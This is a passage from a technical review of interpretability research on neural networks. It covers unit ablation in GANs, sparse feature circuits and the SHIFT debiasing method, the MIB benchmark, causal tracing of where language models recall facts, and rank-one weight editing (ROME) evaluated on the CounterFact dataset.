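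Insertion is more prone to this problem. Turning on twenty door units at full strength in the middle of the sky probably produces activations unlike any the generator computes by itself. The door might be missing because the generator learned a rule about where doors belong, or just because its later layers respond weakly to such an odd combination.

Later experiments on language models often use activation patching, which replaces a part's value with its value from another run instead of a fixed value. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) prefer this method in *MIB* because each part then takes only values it would really take. However, a value from one run can still be inconsistent with the rest of the run it is placed in.

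Another difficulty is that several units can have the same effect. In a kitchen generator, the peak activation of one window unit predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether the image contained a large window. But the generator also produced many large windows while that unit was inactive, so other units can probably cause them too.

Testing units one at a time can hide interactions between them. If either of two units is enough to produce a window, removing one changes nothing, so both score zero, even though removing both makes the window disappear. If the window needs both units, removing either one destroys it, so each gets full credit for the same window. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, examine such interactions in activation patching, which scores each part of a model separately.

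GAN Dissection adjusts the strength of every unit at the same time, so it can find units that work together. The classifier study ranked units individually, then tested the top 20 as a group. The network could barely recognise a ski resort using the other 492 units, but it did almost as well with the 20 alone as with the full layer. This is good evidence that the network relies on those 20 units for that class and has no effective backup in the same layer.

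A harder problem is that the unit may be the wrong thing to remove. If a unit responds to both dog faces and cupcakes, ablating it affects both, and you can't tell from the result what either contributes. Testing larger groups of units doesn't help, because each added unit may also respond to other, unrelated concepts.

### Choosing what to intervene on

The group took up this problem after Bau moved to Northeastern. In a survey of mediators published in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026, Mueller and colleagues argue that the right part to intervene on depends on the study's purpose.

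If researchers only want to know where in a model something happens, they can test every layer, attention head or neuron in turn. This may be enough to edit the model, even if nobody understands how that part works. If they have a hypothesis about the steps the model takes, they can search for the combination of neurons that behaves like one of those steps. If they have no hypothesis, Mueller and colleagues recommend starting with directions that an automatic method has learned from unlabeled activations.

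Hypotheses about what a model represents can be wrong in ways that are hard to foresee. A model trained on the board game Othello turned out to represent "my pieces" and "my opponent's pieces", which swap with every turn. Researchers had expected it to represent squares as black or white, and a search based on colours alone could miss the representation it uses.

The argument for using directions rests on *superposition*, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few at a time. Suppose a layer has two neurons and three concepts, with directions spaced 120 degrees apart:

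A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Zeroing the first neuron removes A completely but also distorts B and C. Zeroing the second distorts B and C without affecting A. No single-neuron ablation removes only B, although an experimenter who knew B's direction could subtract it.

Even a direction may be too simple to represent some concepts. Some language models, for example, represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which takes two dimensions. The survey calls for more work on such shapes, and on groups of parts that span several layers, because most current methods look for single directions within one layer.

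### Circuits made of features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, put the recommendation to use learned directions into practice. They worked with Pythia-70M, a small language model with 70 million parameters. For each layer's attention output, MLP output and hidden state, they trained a **sparse autoencoder**, which rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

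*x* = *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + … + *b* + ε

Each *v* is a direction, called a **feature**, and each *f* is the strength of that feature for the current input. The constant *b* is the same for every input, and ε is what the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large strengths, so most strengths are zero for any one input. There are 64 times as many features as numbers in the vector.

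The team treated these features as parts of the model and searched for the ones that affect a particular behaviour. One test was whether the model chooses a verb that agrees with its subject:

1. Run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and compare how strongly it favours "are" over "is".
2. Estimate each feature's indirect effect on that preference, using the feature's value from the other input.
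3. Keep the features whose effect exceeds a threshold, and find the important connections between them in a similar way. The result is a **circuit**.
4. Read the texts that activate each remaining feature and label it.

Because testing every feature with its own run would take too long, the method estimates each effect by multiplying the change in the feature by the gradient. The gradient is the rate at which the preference responds to a tiny change in that feature. If the feature goes from 2 to 5 and the gradient is 0.1, the estimated effect is 0.3. Two forward runs and one backward pass give an estimate for every feature at once. The estimate is poor in the earliest layers, where the response is far from linear, so the team used gradients from ten points between the two values.

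To check a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average value and measured how much of the model's behaviour remained:

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(nothing))

Here *m* is the model's average preference for the correct verb, and "nothing" means that every part has its average value. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model. Circuits with fewer than 100 parts explained most of the behaviour, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. ("Neuron" here means any single number in one of the model's activation vectors, a broader use than in the MLP layer alone.)

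That comparison makes the features look somewhat better than they are, because the small circuits also include the leftover terms, ε. Nobody can interpret these terms, each of which combines many numbers. They account for 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations. When Marks and colleagues removed the leftover terms of the hidden states, performance dropped sharply.

A circuit small enough to label by hand also explains less of the model's behaviour. The researchers labelled an 86-part circuit for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete" and not with "managers". Some of its features detect whether the subject is singular or plural. Others detect the end of the clause about the managers, where that information is needed again. These features show how the model could solve the problem, but the circuit has a faithfulness of 0.21,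 which means it accounts for about a fifth of the measured behaviour.

### Removing an unwanted cue

The group tested whether these features are useful by using them to repair a flawed classifier. They trained the classifier on short biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could fit the labels equally well by recognising profession, gender or both. They then tested it on biographies of equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Its answers matched gender 87.4% of the time and profession only 61.9%.

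The repair method is called SHIFT. The researchers found a circuit of 67 features that affected the classifier's answers and read the texts that activated each one. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, many of which concerned gendered language, and set all 55 to zero.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
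| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The worst group is the one of the four combinations of gender and profession that the classifier handles least well. Because the test set is balanced, the predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender about 50% of the time. Removing the features and retraining on the original biased data produced a classifier nearly as good as one trained on balanced labels.

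The researchers had to give up on a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. The neurons in the table come from an easier test, in which the researchers used the balanced labels to find the neurons most responsible for the gender cue. Removing those neurons still worked less well than removing features that people had chosen by reading. This is the paper's strongest evidence that features are useful in practice.

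The test covered only one small model, two professions and a cue that the researchers had planted. They say that SHIFT doesn't require anyone to know the unwanted cue in advance, but the people judging the features knew to expect gender, and a cue that nobody suspects may be harder to recognise. The method also needs a trained autoencoder for every part of the model it examines, which takes a lot of computation for large models.

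### Testing features against plain neurons

New methods of this sort often come with their own tests, which makes them hard to compare. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, gives them shared tasks and scores. The group built it with Belinkov and researchers from several other institutions. The tasks are to identify who received an object in a sentence, do simple arithmetic, answer multiple-choice questions about colours, and answer school science questions. The benchmark has two tracks.

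The circuit track tests whether a method can find the connections that matter for a task. It keeps only the connections the method ranks highest, from 0.1% to 100% of them, and measures faithfulness at each size. Methods that estimate effects from gradients did best overall. Exact patching, which measures each connection's effect instead of estimating it, sometimes did worse. On the sentence task in Qwen-2.5, exact patching scored 0.49 and the best gradient method scored 0.01, where 0 is perfect.

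Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching performed worse because it is so slow that they had to run it on fewer examples. They also point out that it tests each connection alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. The gradient methods have that second weakness too, so it can't explain the gap by itself.

The second track is closer to the question of which parts to use. It starts from a hypothesis about a step in the model's calculation, such as "the correct answer is the fourth option", and a method has to find the part of a hidden state that holds this information. The benchmark tests the method by copying that part from a question where the second option is correct into the original run. If the method has found the right part, the model should now answer the original question with the letter of its second option.

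The table gives the percentage of swaps after which the model answered as predicted, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| What the method changes | Position of the answer, Gemma-2 | Country of a city, Gemma-2 | Carried digit in addition, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned for the hypothesis | 77 (93) | 57 (67) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 63 (84) | 53 (65) | 47 (58) |
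| Selected autoencoder features | 51 (65) | 49 (56) | 38 (55) |
| The whole hidden state | 44 (77) | 49 (57) | 35 (45) |

Distributed alignment search, which rotates the hidden state's axes, did best. This is unsurprising, since it learns the directions that make the swaps come out as the hypothesis predicts. The comparison between neurons and autoencoder features is fairer, because the same procedure selected both. Overall, the features did no better than the neurons, and in these three cases they did worse.

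The results for the carried digit are weak for every method. The models may not carry a digit the way people do, or they may represent it in a form that these methods can't isolate. *MIB* can't distinguish a poor method from a wrong hypothesis when all the scores are low.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entries, submitted to a competition built on the benchmark, improved on these baselines. On the second track, methods that can learn non-linear representations made large gains. On the circuit track, combining several methods and discarding parts with unstable effects improved results.

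The benchmark and *Sparse Feature Circuits* seem to disagree partly because they measure different things. In the benchmark, researchers already know which variable they want, and an automatic procedure can pick out a group of neurons without anyone having to understand them. SHIFT depends on a person reading each part and deciding whether it belongs. A feature can be easier to read than a neuron but less suitable for making a precise change. The studies also used different models and autoencoders, so some of the disagreement may come from the quality of the features.

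The claim that circuits need far more neurons than features is also disputed. The title of a more recent paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), states that a circuit can need only a small share of a model's neurons.

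## Where a language model recalls a fact

A language model that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" has to get the city from its weights, because the prompt doesn't mention it. In 2022 Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to search a whole model for where this happens. They concluded that the model mostly recalls the fact in its middle MLP layers, while it processes the end of the subject's name. Researchers have since repeated the search on many other models and usually found the same broad pattern, but its details and meaning are less certain than they first seemed.

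### Tracing one fact

The method treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. Here the subject is the Space Needle, the relation is "is located in the city of", and the object is Seattle. The prompt gives the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the object.

Causal tracing compares the clean, corrupted and restored runs described earlier. To corrupt the prompt, the researchers add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors. They leave the input vectors for the words "is in downtown" unchanged. In each restored run, they restore one clean hidden state, and they repeat this for every token and layer.

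In a model with 48 layers, a prompt of eight tokens needs 8 × 48 = 384 restored runs. The team repeated the process with ten samples of noise.

Here the total effect is how much the probability of "Seattle" falls when the subject is scrambled, and the indirect effect is how much it rises again when one hidden state is restored to its clean value.

### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The correct word had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and about 8.5% in the corrupted ones, and the average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. The largest indirect effects came from two places:

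| What the experimenters restored | Token | Layers | Average indirect effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last of the subject | 15 | 8.7 |
| Ten MLP outputs | Last of the subject | Around 17 | 6.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last of the subject | Peak | 1.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last of the prompt | Around 32 | About 8.0 |

Strong effects in the late layers at the prompt's last token are expected. The model computes its answer from that token's final hidden state, so restoring that state brings back the original answer whatever happened before. The researchers had not expected strong effects at the earlier site, the last token of the subject. This site may matter partly because each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so it is the first position where the subject's whole name is available.

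The team restored MLP and attention outputs ten layers at a time because restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect. The 6.6-point figure is therefore the combined effect of restoring ten layers.

Individual facts can also differ from the average. When the model recalled the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", and the last words of the name mattered little. Its recall of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters likewise did not depend on "Electric". In these cases the first part of the name is enough to identify the company.

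### Cutting out the MLP layers

The researchers also tested whether the MLP layers are necessary at the early site. They again restored a clean hidden state at the last subject token, but froze the MLP outputs at that token to their values from the corrupted run. The restored state could then affect the answer only through routes that avoid those MLP layers.

Under this restriction, hidden states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention outputs instead did not produce this contrast. The natural explanation is that a clean state in a low layer identifies the subject but still needs the middle MLP layers to add something to it, while a state in a higher layer already contains what they added.

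The frozen MLP layers still add outputs computed from a scrambled name, so some of the loss could come from these misleading outputs and not from the missing computation. The attention test has the same weakness but showed no similar loss, which makes that explanation less likely.

From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle MLP layer recognises the subject and adds some of its properties to the hidden state. The properties build up over several layers, and attention in the higher layers copies them to the last token. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

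### Stored, retrieved or passed through

To say that a fact is "located" in certain layers could mean any of the following:

- **Stored there:** the weights of those layers hold the link between the Space Needle and Seattle.
- **Retrieved there:** those layers turn a representation of the Space Needle into one that contains its city.
- **Passed through there:** the hidden state at that point carries something the answer needs, but other parts of the model supply the fact itself.

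A large indirect effect for a hidden state shows only that something necessary passes through it. For example, restoring the vectors of all the subject's tokens before the first layer would undo the noise and recover the entire total effect, but it would not show that the vectors for "Space Needle" contained the fact about Seattle.

The MLP results are better evidence that the middle layers take part in retrieval, because they show that these layers add something to the hidden state that the answer depends on. They don't show whether the layers add "Seattle" itself or a fuller description of the subject that a later part of the model uses to look up the city.

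The claim that a layer stores a fact is about its weights, but causal tracing changes only activations. According to *Weight Patching* (2026), activation patching finds where signals take effect during a run, including places that merely route or combine them. Tracing alone therefore supports the claim that several middle MLP layers help retrieve a fact, but not that they store it. To test their storage hypothesis, Meng and colleagues also edited the weights of an MLP layer. However, Peter Hase and colleagues found that editing weights elsewhere can change a fact too, as Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*.

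### Noise or a different name

The indirect effect also depends on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt. When Meng and colleagues used noise a third as large, it did so little damage that there was hardly anything to restore. Uniform noise and noise matched to the statistics of real token vectors gave effects that were smaller but still large enough to trace. The researchers did not replace the subject with a different real name in any of these checks.

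Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, built 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and restored MLP outputs at the last subject token of GPT-2 XL. The effect of restoring them peaked clearly around layer 16 when the subject had been corrupted with noise, but the peak was much weaker when the subject's name had been swapped for another. Across different numbers of restored layers, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as swapping did.

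They think this happens because noise puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. They found some evidence for this in a different task, where GPT-2 small has to complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the right name, and on clean prompts they gave it an average of 58% of their attention. When the researchers changed the second "John" to "Mary", the heads worked as before with the names reversed. With noise, the heads divided their attention almost evenly between the two names, 26% and 21%, as if the mechanism had stopped working. Restoring the heads that normally guide them brought back the full preference for the right name after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

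A swap may also measure something narrower than noise does. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous European landmarks, so a model given the wrong one still has much of the right information. Restoring an MLP output can then repair only what differs between the two, whereas noise also destroys what they share. This could explain part of the gap between the methods. Zhang and Nanda don't call the noise results illusory, and they found sharper peaks with swaps in some arithmetic tasks.

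Their other two findings bear more directly on how precise a location is. One concerns how to measure the output. Instead of the probability of "Paris", they recommend the *logit difference*, which subtracts the model's raw score for "Rome" from its raw score for "Paris". They added up the effects at the last subject token and divided them by the effects at the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
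|---|---|---|
| Swapped name | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise as the corruption and logit difference as the measure, the middle tokens together had more effect than the last one. The last token's special role therefore comes partly from the choice of measure.

Restoring groups of three, five or ten layers together also produced a peak effect 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one at a time. The layers may perform a computation jointly, or restoring a whole group may keep corrupted information from entering between them. In either case, the peak measures the effect of the whole group and can't correctly be divided among its layers.

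### Recall in several steps

Causal tracing finds states that can restore an answer, but it doesn't show how information moves between them. To study that movement, Geva and colleagues stopped the last token of the prompt from attending to chosen earlier tokens over a range of layers in GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They then measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and did so in earlier layers. So the last token receives information about the requested property first and information about the subject later.

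To see what the subject's hidden state contains by then, the researchers converted it into a ranking of words, as the model does with its final hidden state. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top words for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The team then measured what share of each subject's top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly half. Zeroing ten early MLP layers lowered it by about 88%, while zeroing attention layers lowered it by less than 30%.

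This is the best evidence that the MLP layers retrieve properties and don't merely pass on the subject's name. But they retrieve many properties at once, and only one is needed to complete the prompt. Geva and colleagues found that attention usually selects it. For 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, the model's answer was the top word in the attention output at the last token in at least one layer, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs at the same token. Just before this step, the answer ranked only about 1,000th out of some 50,000 possible tokens in the subject's hidden state, so attention does more than copy what is already most prominent.

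Attention heads may also store some of the facts. The researchers found a head whose weights linked the subject's tokens to the answer in 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL, and in 39.3% of such cases in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, these links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the model. This counts against the view that only MLP layers store facts, but it is too early to say that heads store most of them, because the method for reading a head's weights is approximate and found no such link in most cases.

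In both accounts, the MLP layers build up information at the end of the subject's name, and attention brings it to the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues also separate collecting properties from choosing one, and they place much of the collecting in lower layers than Meng and colleagues did.

### A model without attention or MLP layers

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) at Northeastern tested whether recall depends on the transformer's design by checking for the same pattern in a different kind of model. Mamba is a state-space model, which carries a running summary from token to token instead of using attention to access earlier tokens directly. Each layer has a single block in place of attention and an MLP. One path in the block brings in information from earlier tokens, a gate controls how much gets through, and an output matrix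 adds the result to the hidden state.

The team used 400 facts and a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters. On the advice of Zhang and Nanda, they swapped names, for instance replacing Michael Jordan with Pelé in "Michael Jordan professionally played". They also divided each indirect effect by the total effect, so that 1 means full recovery of the lost probability.

The same two sites appeared, one at the last subject token in the early and middle layers and one at the last prompt token in the late layers. The change between them came abruptly after layer 46. Up to that layer, restoring a hidden state had a strong effect only at the end of the subject. After it, restoring one at the end of the prompt recovered everything. The experiment used no noise, so this result is hard to attribute to noise.

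The roles of the components were less clear. The path that brings in earlier tokens had strong effects only at the late site, much like attention in a transformer. But Sharma and colleagues found no counterpart to the MLP layers, whose outputs had strong effects only at the early site in Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. When they severed each component in turn, the output matrix mattered most at both sites.

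The two positions in the text seem to carry over between the models more than the components used there do. This makes sense because both models read from left to right. They can't look up a fact about a subject until they have read enough of its name, and they must produce the answer at the last token.

### Newer models

The first tracing studies used models that are now small and old. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to repeating them directly on newer models. It tested 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 100 facts for each. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP layers at the last subject token had a large effect, as in the original study. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention layers also had a large effect, in some cases larger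 than that of the MLP layers.

In the severing test, however, severing the attention layer with the most concentrated effect reduced the indirect effect by only 8% in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, while severing the corresponding MLP layer reduced it by 84%. Choe and colleagues argue that information can bypass a severed attention layer. They then zeroed five layers at a time and measured how many of the model's top words still related to the subject. Zeroing early attention layers caused a large drop in most Qwen models, and they concluded that these models store many of their facts there.

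The experiments show that early attention matters more in some model families than the GPT studies suggested, but they don't establish that it stores facts. Early attention also carries information from the earlier tokens of a name to its last token. If the last token of "Space Needle" gets no information from "Space", the model may fail to recognise the subject, wherever it stores the fact.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also found an early attention effect in Qwen, but it was secondary. The study compared four models, including masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden words instead of always writing the next one. All four had an early site at the last subject token, where MLP layers contributed most, and a late site dominated by attention. The early peak was weaker in the diffusion models, even after accounting for each model's confidence in its answers.

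Training a model to follow instructions seems to barely change where it recalls facts. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) traced true and false statements about cities through the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and found almost the same locations in both.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, asked whether such a layer's effect on factual recall comes from a single expert. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, where eight of 128 experts process each token, one expert in layer 44 accounted for 51.4% of the layer's average effect. In Mixtral, which uses two of eight, the most promising expert had no more effect than the other active one, and only the pair stood out when compared with other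 pairs. These experiments restored outputs at the last token of the prompt, so they concern the late site. Lu and colleagues state that the effects they measured do not identify where a model stores its knowledge.

The strongest challenge to a narrow location comes from Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. Natalie Shapira is at Northeastern, and the team ran the experiments with NNsight, the Northeastern group's software library for changing a model's internals. Instead of restoring one state in a damaged run, they looked for the smallest set of layers that has to process the subject for the model to answer correctly:

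1. Find the earliest layer after which the subject's hidden state needs no more processing. To test a layer, feed its output to all later layers in place of the subject's usual states.
2. Starting from the subject's initial vectors, skip as many layers as possible. Fill the skipped layers with states from a prompt about someone else, so that they can't contribute the right fact.
3. Keep the longest jump that still gives the right answer, and repeat from the layer it reaches.

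The researchers did this for 2,000 facts in each of two models. A path's length here includes the initial vectors as one step.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average layer where the main path ends | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average length of the main path | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different, alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
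| Average layer where the alternative path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

In most cases, no single layer was enough to recall the fact. When the team gave the later layers only the state from the end of the main path, Llama answered correctly in about 56% of cases and Qwen in 44%. In the other cases, the answer also depended on the subject's states earlier in the path.

Hochman and colleagues call the view that specific MLP layers store facts "simplistic and misleading". Their results are strong evidence against any claim that one layer holds a given fact, but weaker evidence against the original hypothesis that several MLP layers build up the information together. The method also skips or keeps whole layers, so it can't show whether an effect comes from a layer's MLP or its attention.

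The alternative paths could explain why a model can still recall a fact after an experimenter damages one path to it. However, the team found these paths only by intervening, and it isn't clear that the models use them in an ordinary run.

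## Rewriting a layer's weights to change a fact

Meng and colleagues tested their storage hypothesis by editing the weights of one middle MLP layer. They then checked whether the model gave a new answer about one subject but kept its other answers. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), adapts a technique that Bau developed at MIT for changing image generators.

Both methods treat a layer as a **linear associative memory**, which Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson proposed in 1972. The layer's weight matrix *W* stores a pair of vectors, an input called the **key** *k* and an output called the **value** *v*, if *Wk* is close to *v*. When all the keys are at right angles to each other, the matrix can store one pair per input dimension without error. A trained layer receives far more keys than it has dimensions, so the keys overlap, and changing the value for one usually changes the values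 for others.

### Editing the rules of an image generator

Bau, Liu and colleagues used this idea in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) to let people change all of a GAN's images at once. In their example layer, a key is the 512 activations at one grid position, and its value is the small patch of output that the layer computes from them. Similar places in different images, such as the heads of different horses, tend to have similar keys, so changing the value for one key affects all those places.

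Users don't need to know any of this. They make a change in three steps:

1. **Copy** an object from one generated image, such as a rider's hat. Its activations become the new value.
2. **Paste** it into another image, for instance on a horse's head. The activations already at that place become the key.
3. **Mark the context** by selecting a few similar places in other images, to show how widely the change should apply.

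About eight seconds later, the generator draws horses with hats, including horses in new poses. The researchers also turned church domes into pointed spires and compared their edit with ordinary training on the same examples. They measured unwanted change with LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look to a person (lower is better).

| What the method may change | Dome pixels correctly changed | Change outside the domes |
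|---|---|---|
| One layer, only in the direction set by the key | 92.0% | 0.02 |
| One layer, in any direction | 80.7% | 0.29 |
| All weights | 41.2% | 0.36 |

Restricting the edit to one direction was the most effective way to prevent unwanted changes. It also helped remove watermarks that the generator had learned from stock photographs. In 1,000 images, the original model drew 64 watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Zeroing 60 units, as in GAN Dissection, left four at the bottom and began to distort the rest of the picture. An edit in one direction removed all the watermarks and changed little else.

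Another edit reversed a rule about light in a model that generates images of kitchens. Adding windows normally made the reflections on tables brighter, but after the edit it made them dimmer. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) extended the approach to image classifiers, for example to help one recognise vehicles with wooden wheels.

### Deriving the edit

Let the columns of a matrix *K* be the keys that a layer has stored, and the columns of *V* their values. Assume that the current weights *W* fit these pairs with the least possible squared error. Then *W* satisfies the standard least-squares condition

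*WKK*ᵀ = *VK*ᵀ

The edit has to send a chosen key *k*∗ exactly to a chosen value *v*∗ while keeping the error on the existing pairs as small as possible. The new matrix *Ŵ* therefore solves this problem:

minimise ‖*ŴK* − *V*‖² subject to *Ŵk*∗ = *v*∗

The solution takes four steps:

1. Add the constraint with a vector of Lagrange multipliers, Λ, and set the derivative to zero. This gives *ŴKK*ᵀ = *VK*ᵀ + Λ*k*∗ᵀ.
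2. Subtract the condition for *W*. The values *V* cancel, leaving (*Ŵ* − *W*)*C* = Λ*k*∗ᵀ, where *C* = *KK*ᵀ.
3. Multiply by the inverse of *C*, which is symmetric: *Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ.
4. Require that *Ŵk*∗ = *v*∗ and solve for Λ:

Λ = (*v*∗ − *Wk*∗) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k*∗)

The change is one column vector times one row vector, so it is a rank-one edit. *C* is the keys' uncentred covariance, a measure of how strongly their components vary together, calculated without subtracting the average. Nobody can list the pairs that a trained model has stored, but the formula requires only *C*, which researchers can estimate by running the model on ordinary text. Multiplying *C* by a constant doesn't change the edit, because the constant cancels.

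The assumption about *W* is an idealisation, since nothing in training makes a layer minimise this error. Even if the assumption is false, the formula still gives the edit that changes the layer's outputs least on the sampled keys, measured by total squared error.

### A small example and its side effects

Suppose a layer has stored three keys, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and its weights *W* return every vector unchanged. Its matrix *C* then has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The edit should send *k*∗ = (1, 0) to *v*∗ = (0, 1).

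Here *C*⁻¹*k*∗ = (2/3, −1/3), and its dot product with *k*∗ is 2/3. The new value minus the old one is (−1, 1), and dividing this by 2/3 gives Λ = (−1.5, 1.5). Adding Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ to *W* gives a matrix with the rows (0, 0.5) and (1, 0.5).

| Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) |

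The output for any key *k* changes by Λ times the number (*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k*. For the key (1, 2), that number is 2/3 − 2/3 = 0, so the output doesn't change. For (0, 1), it is −1/3, so the output moves half as far as it does for *k*∗, in the opposite direction.

The edit changes the output for (0, 1), even though (0, 1) is at right angles to *k*∗, because the formula minimizes the total squared error on (0, 1) and (1, 1) without protecting either key in particular. A matrix with the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1) would also send *k*∗ to *v*∗ and would leave (0, 1) alone, but it would send (1, 1) to (0, 2), a squared error of 2. The formula gives a matrix with a squared error of 0.5 on each key, for a total of 1. If (0, 1) were the key for another subject in a language model, the edit would slightly alter what the model retrieves about that subject.

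### From images to facts

In ROME, *W* is the second weight matrix of an MLP layer. The key is the list of neuron activations at the last token of the subject's name, and the value is the vector that the layer adds to the hidden state there. To make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris, Meng and colleagues would proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on 50 short texts that end in "Space Needle", each beginning with random words, and average the neuron activations at the last token. The average is *k*∗.
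2. Search by gradient descent for a vector *v*∗ that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A second term in the search penalises changes to the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a", so that the model keeps treating it as the same kind of thing.
3. Estimate *C* from Wikipedia text and apply the formula.

The second step is to find any vector that leads the model to answer "Paris", whether or not the layer ever supplied "Seattle". The formula gives the new weights directly in transformers, but in GANs further non-linear steps follow the multiplication, so Bau's team had to find Λ by gradient descent. Sharma and colleagues also tried ROME on each of three matrices in a Mamba layer.

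### CounterFact

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built **CounterFact**, a set of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". (Curie was a physicist.) Earlier tests often used new answers that the model already found likely, so they chose answers that it rated as less likely than the truth. They used three main measures:

- **Efficacy** is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the true one.
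- The **paraphrase score** is the same share for rewordings of the prompt.
- The **neighbourhood score** is the share of prompts about similar subjects, such as another physicist, for which the true answer still has the higher probability.

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low. These are the results for GPT-2 XL, in per cent:

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Combined |
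|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND, a trained editing network | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

The other methods either failed on rewordings or changed the answers for similar subjects. ROME mostly avoided both problems, and its neighbourhood score was close to that of the unedited model. After the edit about Pierre Curie, the model wrote that he had worked with a fellow physician and invented the first vaccine, but it still described Robert Millikan as an astronomer, as it had before. (Millikan was also a physicist, so the model was wrong from the start.)

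Fifteen volunteers compared texts about 50 edited facts. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact than text from limited fine-tuning, but 1.3 times less likely to rate it as more fluent. This loss of fluency had not shown up in the automatic measures.

Two features of the test make high scores easier to reach. The new answer only has to be more probable than the true one, so it may not be what the model would actually write. The paraphrases also keep the subject's name unchanged, so they tend to produce a key close to *k*∗.

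### Thousands of facts at once

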